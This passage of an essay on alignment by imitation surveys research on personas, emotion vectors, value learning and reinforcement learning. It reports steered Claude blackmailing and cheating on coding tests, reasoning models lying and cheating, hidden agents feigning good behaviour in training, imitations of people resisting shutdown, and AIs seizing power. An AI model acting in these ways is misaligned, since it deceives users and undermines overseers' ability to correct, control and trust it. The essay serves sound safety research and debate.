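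Even if these neurons encode value in this sense, they encode a forecast, and a model could forecast failure without minding it, as a student can during an exam. One could test what the neurons track by telling the model to get the answer wrong on purpose. As the model heads for a wrong answer, their estimate should fall if they forecast correctness and rise if they track progress toward the model's current aim. The evil-persona experiment is a similar test of the preference vector, and on Gemma the vector's rating followed the model's current aim.

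### Does anything beyond the persona have goals?

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) offers a theory that fits many of these results. Under this theory, a language model learns during pretraining to simulate the people and characters in its text. Post-training then selects and refines one persona, the Assistant, and each training example is evidence about what the Assistant is like.

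The theory explains why models fine-tuned to write insecure code without being asked can start expressing a wish to harm people in unrelated conversations. Someone who slips security holes into other people's code is probably malicious, so the training makes a malicious Assistant more likely. The effect disappears if the prompts in the training data ask for insecure code, because writing it is then only a sign of obedience.

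Evidence from inside models also supports the theory. In GPT-4o, the feature that most strongly controls this side effect is also active on quotes from morally dubious characters in ordinary text. Another study found a direction that distinguishes the Assistant from other personas. This direction already exists in base models, where it seems to represent helpful, professional people. Marks and colleagues warn that researchers may find features reused from pretraining easier to interpret than new ones, which would make the theory look better supported than it is.

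They don't claim that the Assistant explains everything a model does, and researchers disagree about what else might have goals. On one view, the network is like an operating system that runs the Assistant but has no goals of its own. On the opposite view, the human-like behaviour is a mask worn by an alien agent, called a "shoggoth" after a fictional monster. On an intermediate view, a simple mechanism could pursue a goal by switching between personas. Suppose a model can simulate Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Training the model to deny knowing about the 2024 Olympics could teach it to switch to Bob whenever the subject comes up. The user would be misled even though neither persona lies, since Bob doesn't know about those Olympics.

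In one experiment, the Assistant's preferences affected how the model completed a user's message. The user says they will flip a coin to choose between two tasks, one about the odds of rolling a seven with two dice and the other about poisoning a city's water. The message breaks off just before the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued it with the result that selects the dice problem 88% of the time and the result that selects the poisoning task 1% of the time. Across 50 versions of this test, the base model typically gave each side of the coin about a 50% chance.

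Post-training clearly did more than teach the model what the Assistant should say. But Marks and colleagues point out that each view can explain the result. The model may have acquired its own preferences, it may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would want, or the Assistant's traits may affect everything the model writes.

Gilg and colleagues tested whether a single agent lies behind the personas they studied. If the default assistant were always present underneath, a probe trained on one persona and tested on another should make errors that lean toward the assistant's preferences. The errors leaned more toward the preferences of the persona the probe was trained on. After the researchers adjusted for this, the errors did not lean especially toward the assistant, and they leaned slightly more toward a mathematician persona. This is evidence against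 one simple version of the hidden-agent view, but an agent whose goals mattered only in rare situations would have little effect on choices between everyday tasks.

Marks and colleagues expect training to reuse personas where it can, because adapting an existing character is easier than building a new agent. They also note that networks can learn to pursue goals without human examples, as chess programs trained purely by reinforcement learning have done. Language models have more opportunity to do the same when they get more reinforcement learning after pretraining.

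### How close are the human counterparts?

People feel desperate because of inherited drives and what has happened to them, whereas Claude's "desperate" vector comes from learning how writers describe desperate people, with some adjustment in post-training. Recent training text also includes a lot about earlier AI assistants, so a base model playing an assistant may get some of its preferences by imitating them. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models have more similar utilities, and suggest overlapping training data as the cause. Developers' similar ideas of good conduct could have the same effect.

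Even if a model shares a human concept of an emotion, that concept may not influence its judgement as it does in people. In Saim and Jiang (2026), *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, language models rated how acceptable various acts were on a seven-point scale. Adding a positive phrase such as "Feeling joy" to the description raised the average rating by up to 1.21 points, and adding a negative one lowered it by up to 1.15. Larger models generally changed their ratings less, and human raters showed no systematic shift. However, the emotion belonged to the person describing the act, so the experiment tests how models read emotional words better than it tests how an emotion of their own would affect them.

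Someone who has just had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence, whereas Claude's emotion vectors mostly reflect whichever emotion matters for the next few words. Sofroniew and colleagues trained a separate probe to find a lasting mood, using dialogues in which characters hid their feelings or talked about something else. It did well on similar dialogues, but on ordinary text it responded to passages with little emotional content. The model can look back at earlier text, so it may be able to act consistently without storing a mood. Gemma's preferences are also easy to replace. One paragraph about Damien Kross reversed its rating of harm, and few people's values change that readily.

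**Bodily needs.** During a long coding session, the "desperate" vector became active when Claude noted how much of its token allowance it had used. A person running out of money or food might react similarly, but would also have a racing heart, stress hormones and eventually hunger. Mazeika and colleagues report that GPT-4o's choices between money now and money later follow the same hyperbolic curve as people's, although GPT-4o has no living expenses and doesn't experience the wait.

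**Learning from reward.** When a person gets an unexpected reward, dopamine registers the surprise and changes connections in the brain, so that the person is more likely to repeat whatever led to the reward. The "dopamine neurons" that Xu and colleagues describe register something like surprise while the model writes, but the model's weights stay fixed, so the next conversation starts from the same network. The weights do change during reinforcement learning, but the reward is then a score that the developers' software calculates outside the model.

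## What the evidence implies for alignment by imitation

In AI safety, alignment means getting an AI system to act as people intend. One alignment plan relies on the imitation that comes before reinforcement learning. People rarely pursue their goals by every means available. They keep inconvenient promises, care what happens to strangers and stop work at the end of the day. In the plan's strongest form, a model that imitates people well enough inherits this restraint and concern along with their skills. The model can also imitate cruel people, but it can already play considerate characters, so post-training only has to select one of them, as the persona selection model describes.

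The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, gives a further reason for hope. Evolution could not aim human motives directly at spreading genes, because our ancestors had no concept of a gene. A language model has a concept of honesty before developers begin to shape its conduct, so training has a better chance of attaching its motives to honesty itself. (As he acknowledges, a model can know what honesty is without caring about it.)

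### Learning values from feedback

In *Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values*, Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2024) tested whether a system that groups actions as people do learns people's values faster and does less harm while learning. They wrote descriptions of 50 actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi ride. Two hundred people each rated the similarity of 140 pairs of actions from 0 to 100, which gave each of the 1,225 possible pairs more than 20 ratings. Another 200 people rated the individual actions on ten qualities, with 20 people assigned to each quality. The researchers call all ten qualities "values", though the word only loosely fits difficulty and enjoyability.

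The learning task was a multi-armed bandit, a problem in which a player chooses among many slot machines with unknown average payouts and can learn about a machine only by playing it. Here, actions took the place of machines, and the reward for each action was people's average rating of it on one of the ten qualities, plus a little noise. On each of 1,000 turns, the learner chose among actions drawn at random from a set of 25. It favoured those it expected to have high rewards but sometimes tried ones it was unsure about. It then chose among the other 25 actions, which it had never tried, without any further learning.

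The learner knew nothing about the actions except a fixed table of how similar each pair was. It used the table to predict the rating of an untried action from the ratings of actions it had tried:

$$\hat{y} = K_*^\top K^{-1} y$$

Here $y$ lists the known ratings, $K$ holds the similarities among the tried actions, and $K_*$ holds the similarities between the new action and each tried one. Suppose stealing a coin scored 40 points below the midpoint, buying a coffee scored 30 above it, and the two have a similarity of zero in the table. If refusing to pay the taxi has a similarity of 0.8 to stealing and 0.1 to buying coffee, the prediction is 0.8 × (−40) + 0.1 × 30 = −29, and the learner avoids it. If those two similarities are swapped, perhaps because taxis and coffee are both things people buy, the prediction is +20 and the learner refuses to pay.

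The tables came from 20 language models. For 16 of them, the researchers measured distances between the models' numerical representations of the actions. They asked the other four, all GPT models, how related each pair of actions was. The models' tables had correlations with the human table ranging from 0.06 to 0.40. The table below shows how this similarity to the human table correlated with the learner's results.

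| Quality to learn | Average rating while learning | Bad actions while learning | Average rating on untried actions | Bad actions on untried actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morality | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.63 | −0.69 |
| Compassion | 0.33 | 0.13 | 0.53 | −0.56 |
| Fairness | 0.15 | −0.18 | 0.35 | −0.34 |
| Honesty | 0.08 | −0.12 | 0.41 | −0.29 |
| Integrity | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.61 | −0.51 |
| Loyalty | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.60 | −0.56 |
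| Social status | 0.13 | −0.19 | 0.55 | −0.66 |
| Popularity | 0.24 | −0.20 | 0.45 | −0.58 |
| Enjoyability | 0.31 | −0.15 | 0.23 | −0.22 |
| Difficulty | 0.13 | −0.17 | −0.24 | 0.22 |

A more human-like table helped with untried actions for every quality except difficulty, which the researchers suggest varies too much from person to person. The effect on harm during learning is less clear. For morality, compassion, integrity and loyalty, more human-like tables led to slightly more "bad" actions, meaning those that people rated below 50. Wynn and colleagues found that the additional bad actions scored just below 50, while severely bad actions became rarer. With only 20 models, the weaker correlations are not strong evidence.

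Two further tests strengthen the main result. When the researchers gradually moved each model's table toward the human one, the learner improved on every measure. They also compared the human table with one based on the length of each description. With the human table, the learner averaged a morality rating of 71 on untried actions and chose about 18 bad ones in 1,000 turns. With the length table, it averaged 52 and chose 438. The length table did better during learning when the payout was description length, so the human table isn't better for every purpose.

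This is good evidence that human-like representations make human values easier to learn. It is much weaker evidence that they give a learner those values, because people's ratings supplied the reward throughout. Reversing the sign of every rating in the formula reverses every prediction. A learner with a perfectly human similarity table and a reward for cruelty would therefore learn cruelty as quickly as another learns compassion, and would extend it to new cases just as well. The human table may also already contain some of the values being learned, since two wrongs can seem similar partly because both are wrong.

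The researchers also had nine chat models play the game in words, choosing actions for an imaginary person. Most averaged less than one immoral action per run, and how closely they matched people was only weakly correlated with average rating (0.10). Evidently, the models could roughly predict how people would rate the actions or had learned in post-training to avoid the bad ones, but the experiment can't distinguish between these explanations.

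### Does predicting people require resembling them?

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI training produces a tangle of strange drives that happened to lead to rewarded behaviour. On this view, a model's friendly manner is a mask, and learning to predict people doesn't make it similar to them.

*GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (Yudkowsky, 2023) explains why a model might predict human text well without resembling the people who wrote it. Suppose a web page lists a large number followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the page could pick the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right has to factor the number to predict the factors. Predicting text can therefore be much harder than writing it, and may require different methods. A predictor also need not share the mistakes it predicts, just as an actress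 can know someone well enough to predict his mistakes and reproduce them on stage without being prone to them herself. Yudkowsky concludes that it would be surprising if language models ended up thinking as people do.

He is right about the task, but as one reader replied under the essay, we can't infer from the training task alone what kind of system it produces. The essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* makes a similar point about people, whose brains also predict what they will sense next.

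*And All the Shoggoths Merely Players*, a dialogue between a fictional pessimist and a fictional optimist, examines a version of the actress argument. The pessimist says that predicting the conversation in a bar doesn't make you drunk, and that being drunk would only make prediction harder. The optimist answers that a small network trained to predict the answers to clock arithmetic learns to do clock arithmetic. The pessimist objects that arithmetic is only knowledge, whereas being nice also depends on motive. The optimist's better reply is that an actress has goals of her own before she learns a part. A language model starts from random weights, and nobody has shown that it has goals of its own separate from the part it plays.

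The experiments partly support both sides. Centaur predicted people's choices well but often didn't explore as they do when it made its own choices, as we would expect if the mask argument were right. The results on emotion vectors favour the optimist. Strengthening Claude's "desperate" vector made it more likely to blackmail someone, so its knowledge of desperate characters seems to affect its own conduct somewhat. The search for a default assistant underneath Gemma's other personas also favours the optimist, since it found no sign of one. This isn't wholly reassuring, because the same preference vector served the evil persona too.

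Cohen and Hutter give a reason to doubt that pure imitation would produce a hidden agent, meaning one with its own goals that behaves well during training so that training won't change it. A network containing such an agent would also need a part that predicts what people do. During training, the agent's only useful job would be to pass on that part's predictions, which a fixed connection could do equally well. Training should therefore gradually remove the agent or use its weights for something more useful. Cohen and Hutter don't regard this argument as conclusive, and it doesn't cover reinforcement learning, which can reward an agent for finding ways to succeed that no demonstrator showed it.

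### Why people imitate

Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 2*, objects to the plan on different grounds. Pretraining a language model to predict "a" in a given context also makes it more likely to write "a" there. By contrast, a child who hears a word can learn to expect the sound, but saying it requires sending commands to the larynx and tongue. Byrnes argues that people imitate others because they want to, and that this desire ultimately comes from innate drives. For example, you are more likely to try skateboarding if someone you admire takes it up, and less likely if someone you despise does.

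Byrnes gives the example of seeing a man called Ahmed in a queue for ice cream. An observer with no social drives learns that the queue leads to ice cream, and joins it if she wants some. Most people also feel sorry for Ahmed if he looks sad, or wonder whether it would be embarrassing to stand next to him. Byrnes expects an AI trained only by reward to be like the first observer. It would learn a great deal about what people want, but would treat this only as information.

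None of the experiments on models tests this account of human motivation directly, and parts of it may be wrong. But even if imitation in language models does differ in kind from human learning, that needn't make it less safe. Byrnes thinks the difference makes current models safer. A language model doesn't need a reason to behave as people do, and he expects human-like desires to come along with the behaviour they produce. He finds it implausible that the niceness of current models is a front for a scheme. Byrnes (2026), in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, repeats that a system trained by imitation isn't ruthless by default. (ASI is artificial superintelligence, or AI far more capable than people.)

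He is pessimistic about future systems. He thinks language models can't go far beyond what people already know if they keep getting their abilities mainly from imitation. The only way he sees past that limit is to select for whatever achieves a goal, through reinforcement learning and planning. He thinks this favours ruthless behaviour unless the reward specifically discourages it, and that nobody yet knows how to write such a reward. For example, an AI rewarded for making people happy might drug them, and one penalised for lying might learn to avoid getting caught.

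Byrnes uses a made-up example about a difficult proof to show how much of current models' ability comes from imitation. A network with random weights has a $10^{-50}$ chance of writing the proof correctly. The chance rises to 0.1% after pretraining, 1% after training on people's ratings, and 30% after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Overall, the chance doubles 164 times, and 156 of those doublings, or 95%, come from pretraining.

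This is a poor guide to motives, though it may be a reasonable way to think about ability. If a model is equally likely to play an honest character and a dishonest one, doubling the probability of the dishonest one makes the model always dishonest. A training stage that adds little ability can still change how the model uses the ability it has.

### What reinforcement learning keeps

Developers often limit how far reinforcement learning can move a model from the imitator it started as, by adding a penalty on the KL divergence between the two. Let $p_0(a)$ be the imitator's probability of taking action $a$, $r(a)$ the reward, and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. The probabilities that best balance reward against penalty are

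$$p(a) = \frac{p_0(a)\,e^{r(a)/\beta}}{\sum_{a'} p_0(a')\,e^{r(a')/\beta}}$$

Reinforcement learning erodes the habits a model learned by imitation when they reduce its reward, but preserves them when they don't affect it. For example, imitation might teach a model that runs a shop's inbox to return a customer's $94 overpayment 72% of the time. If returning and keeping the money earn the same reward, reinforcement learning leaves that figure at 72%. If keeping the money earns 1 more unit of reward, the figure falls to 49% with $\beta = 1$ and 4.5% with $\beta = 0.25$.

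The formula also limits how much comfort we can take from the fact that people almost never do certain things. Suppose the imitator would sabotage a rival's shop one time in a million, and this earns 1 more than anything else it could do. With $\beta = 0.05$, the best policy is to sabotage the rival 99.8% of the time. (In practice, training can reinforce an action only if the model tries it, and a one-in-a-million action may never come up.)

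Byrnes describes the same process in terms of character. After pretraining, a model produces a lot of lasting nice behaviour, a little nice behaviour that would turn treacherous given the opportunity, and much that is incoherent or grumpy. Training on people's ratings removes most of the incoherent and grumpy behaviour, but it rewards both kinds of nice behaviour alike, so their ratio stays the same. Training on checkable results then rewards success however the model achieves it, and the treacherous share grows. He cites reports that newer reasoning models lie and cheat more than their predecessors, although some learned this from faulty tests that could be passed by cheating.

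Better tests can fix some of these problems. The optimist in the dialogue describes an agent that learned to collect a coin at the right-hand end of a video game level. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still ran to the right. Moving the coin in a couple of percent of training levels was enough to correct this. The pessimist asks whether anyone could have predicted the failure, since with a powerful system there may be no chance to correct it afterwards.

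So far, reinforcement learning hasn't erased the good character that imitation made available. Claude's preference for misaligned activities was weaker after post-training than before. The host of *Interview with Steven Byrnes on his mainline takeoff* sought Byrnes out after finding that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had become surprisingly capable and was still friendly and open to correction. Yet even without steering, Claude sometimes cheated on the coding task designed to tempt it. Friendliness in ordinary use is weaker evidence of how Claude would behave when it could gain by misbehaving.

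Behaviour can also change while the representations behind it remain. The network that stopped showing any knowledge of Korean relearned it quickly. Similarly, a model might keep detailed representations of human values after reinforcement learning has stopped them from guiding its choices. Repeating the steering experiments at intervals during training could test for this. If the "desperate" and preference vectors still predicted tasks and emotions but no longer affected choices, the model's knowledge of people would no longer be shaping its own motives.

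Byrnes expects the influence of imitation to fade as models learn more by themselves. He imagines sealing millions of them in a virtual world for thousands of years in the hope that they develop new sciences. He argues that the models would have to decide which ideas to keep based on what achieves results. With each century, less of what they knew would come from human text. A commenter objected that people have already done this, and their social instincts kept them from being wholly ruthless. The objection is fair, but those instincts keep producing rewards throughout a person's life and every generation inherits them, while a model has only what imitation left in its weights. Developers could keep adding training on good conduct, but the plan would then depend more on that training than on the original imitation.

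### Are human-like motives necessary?

If imitation can't be relied on to supply human motives, safe AI may have to do without them. Carlsmith thinks this might be possible. He accepts that a superintelligence free to shape the far future would probably create a nearly worthless world if its values were even slightly wrong. But developers can instead aim for a system that follows instructions and rejects options such as deceiving its users, resisting shutdown or seizing power.

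Someone with a rule against lying won't tell a lie even if telling the truth now will lead her to tell five lies later. Her refusal depends on the action, not on its long-term results, so the rule gives her no reason to seek power in order to reduce lying in the world. A system could apply such a rule without sharing the human feelings behind it. It might work like an image classifier. Many classifiers are reliable enough to use even though they make mistakes that no person would make.

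Human-like motives might even be a disadvantage. As Carlsmith notes, people generally resist being killed or brainwashed, so a faithful imitation of a person might resist being shut down or retrained.

His argument has several conditions:

- **The aversion to harmful options has to outweigh the temptation.** Developers can reduce temptation by giving many systems only short-term tasks. But people will also want AIs that can work for years toward a goal such as making money, and power is useful for almost any goal of that kind.
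- **Few harmful options can be open.** If a system could easily take over in many different ways, it might find one that its rules didn't cover.
- **The rules have to hold in situations that developers couldn't test.** These include the first occasion on which breaking the rules would succeed. A system that only pretends to follow them during tests would defeat the whole approach.

Strange motives make the last condition harder to meet, because people can't easily predict how such motives will apply in a new case. This is a reason to prefer human-like motives, even if safety doesn't strictly require them. Carlsmith hopes an approach like this could work for AIs of intermediate ability, which could then help with safety research. But he calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on strange drives to restrain AIs that are smarter than people. The steering results show how fragile restraint can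 be, since a small push toward "desperate" made Claude cheat every time.

### Three routes to human-like values

Developers who do want human-like motives could try to get them in at least three ways.

| Route | Where the values come from | Evidence in its favour | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate outputs | Human text and choices | Emotion concepts learned from stories affect Claude's choices | Later training can override them |
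| Train internals toward human data | Similarity ratings or brain recordings | Human-like similarities helped Wynn and colleagues' learners | Similarity doesn't determine which actions the system prefers |
| Build social drives into the reward | A reward function modelled on human instincts | Similar drives seem to work in most people | Nobody knows how to write the reward function |

**Imitating outputs** is by far the cheapest of the three approaches because the text already exists, and it is the only one developers have used on a large scale. It probably works best for motives that people often describe and openly act on.

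Training a model's internals as well as its outputs could rule out some of the internal structures that matching outputs alone allows. In the circuit-distillation experiments, though, this helped only when the researchers paired the right parts, and nobody knows how to pair the parts of a language model with those of a brain. People's ratings of how similar actions are avoid this problem, but researchers would need a lot of them. Fifty actions make 1,225 pairs, and 5,000 make about 12.5 million, although researchers could use a sample. They would also need data on what people prefer, such as activity in reward-related brain regions while people choose, because a thief and a helper can agree on which actions are similar but prefer different ones. Early results aren't encouraging, since fine-tuning models on recordings of brain activity during moral judgement produced no consistent improvement.

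**Building in social drives** is the approach Byrnes is working on. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* proposes two main ingredients for a future AI that learns as the brain does. Sympathy Reward is positive when someone the system regards as a friend seems to feel good, and negative when that person seems to suffer. Alone, it might lead the system to strap everyone to tables on heroin drips. Approval Reward depends on what the system's friends seem to think of it. Byrnes believes that in humans this reward grows into pride in being honest and helpful, and into respect for other people's wishes. He would leave out the human drives to enjoy an enemy's suffering and to pick fights.

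The system would also have to care about the right beings. People's sympathy usually extends to their families and almost never to bacteria, and they disagree about flies. An AI might leave people out, or spend resources on the welfare of teddy bears. Byrnes argues both sides of a further problem with approval. People may behave well partly because they could get caught, and a powerful enough AI wouldn't have that worry. It might even alter people's minds to make them adore it. But people also try to live up to figures who can neither catch them nor be brainwashed, such as cartoon heroes.

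Both drives require the system to tell what people feel and think. A language model has already learned a lot about this from text, so developers might use its representations to calculate the reward. But training a system to maximise that reward would push it to find situations that the model wrongly classifies as happiness or approval, much as Rong and Kleiman-Weiner's simulated agent exploited its faulty copy of the caregiver's rewards.
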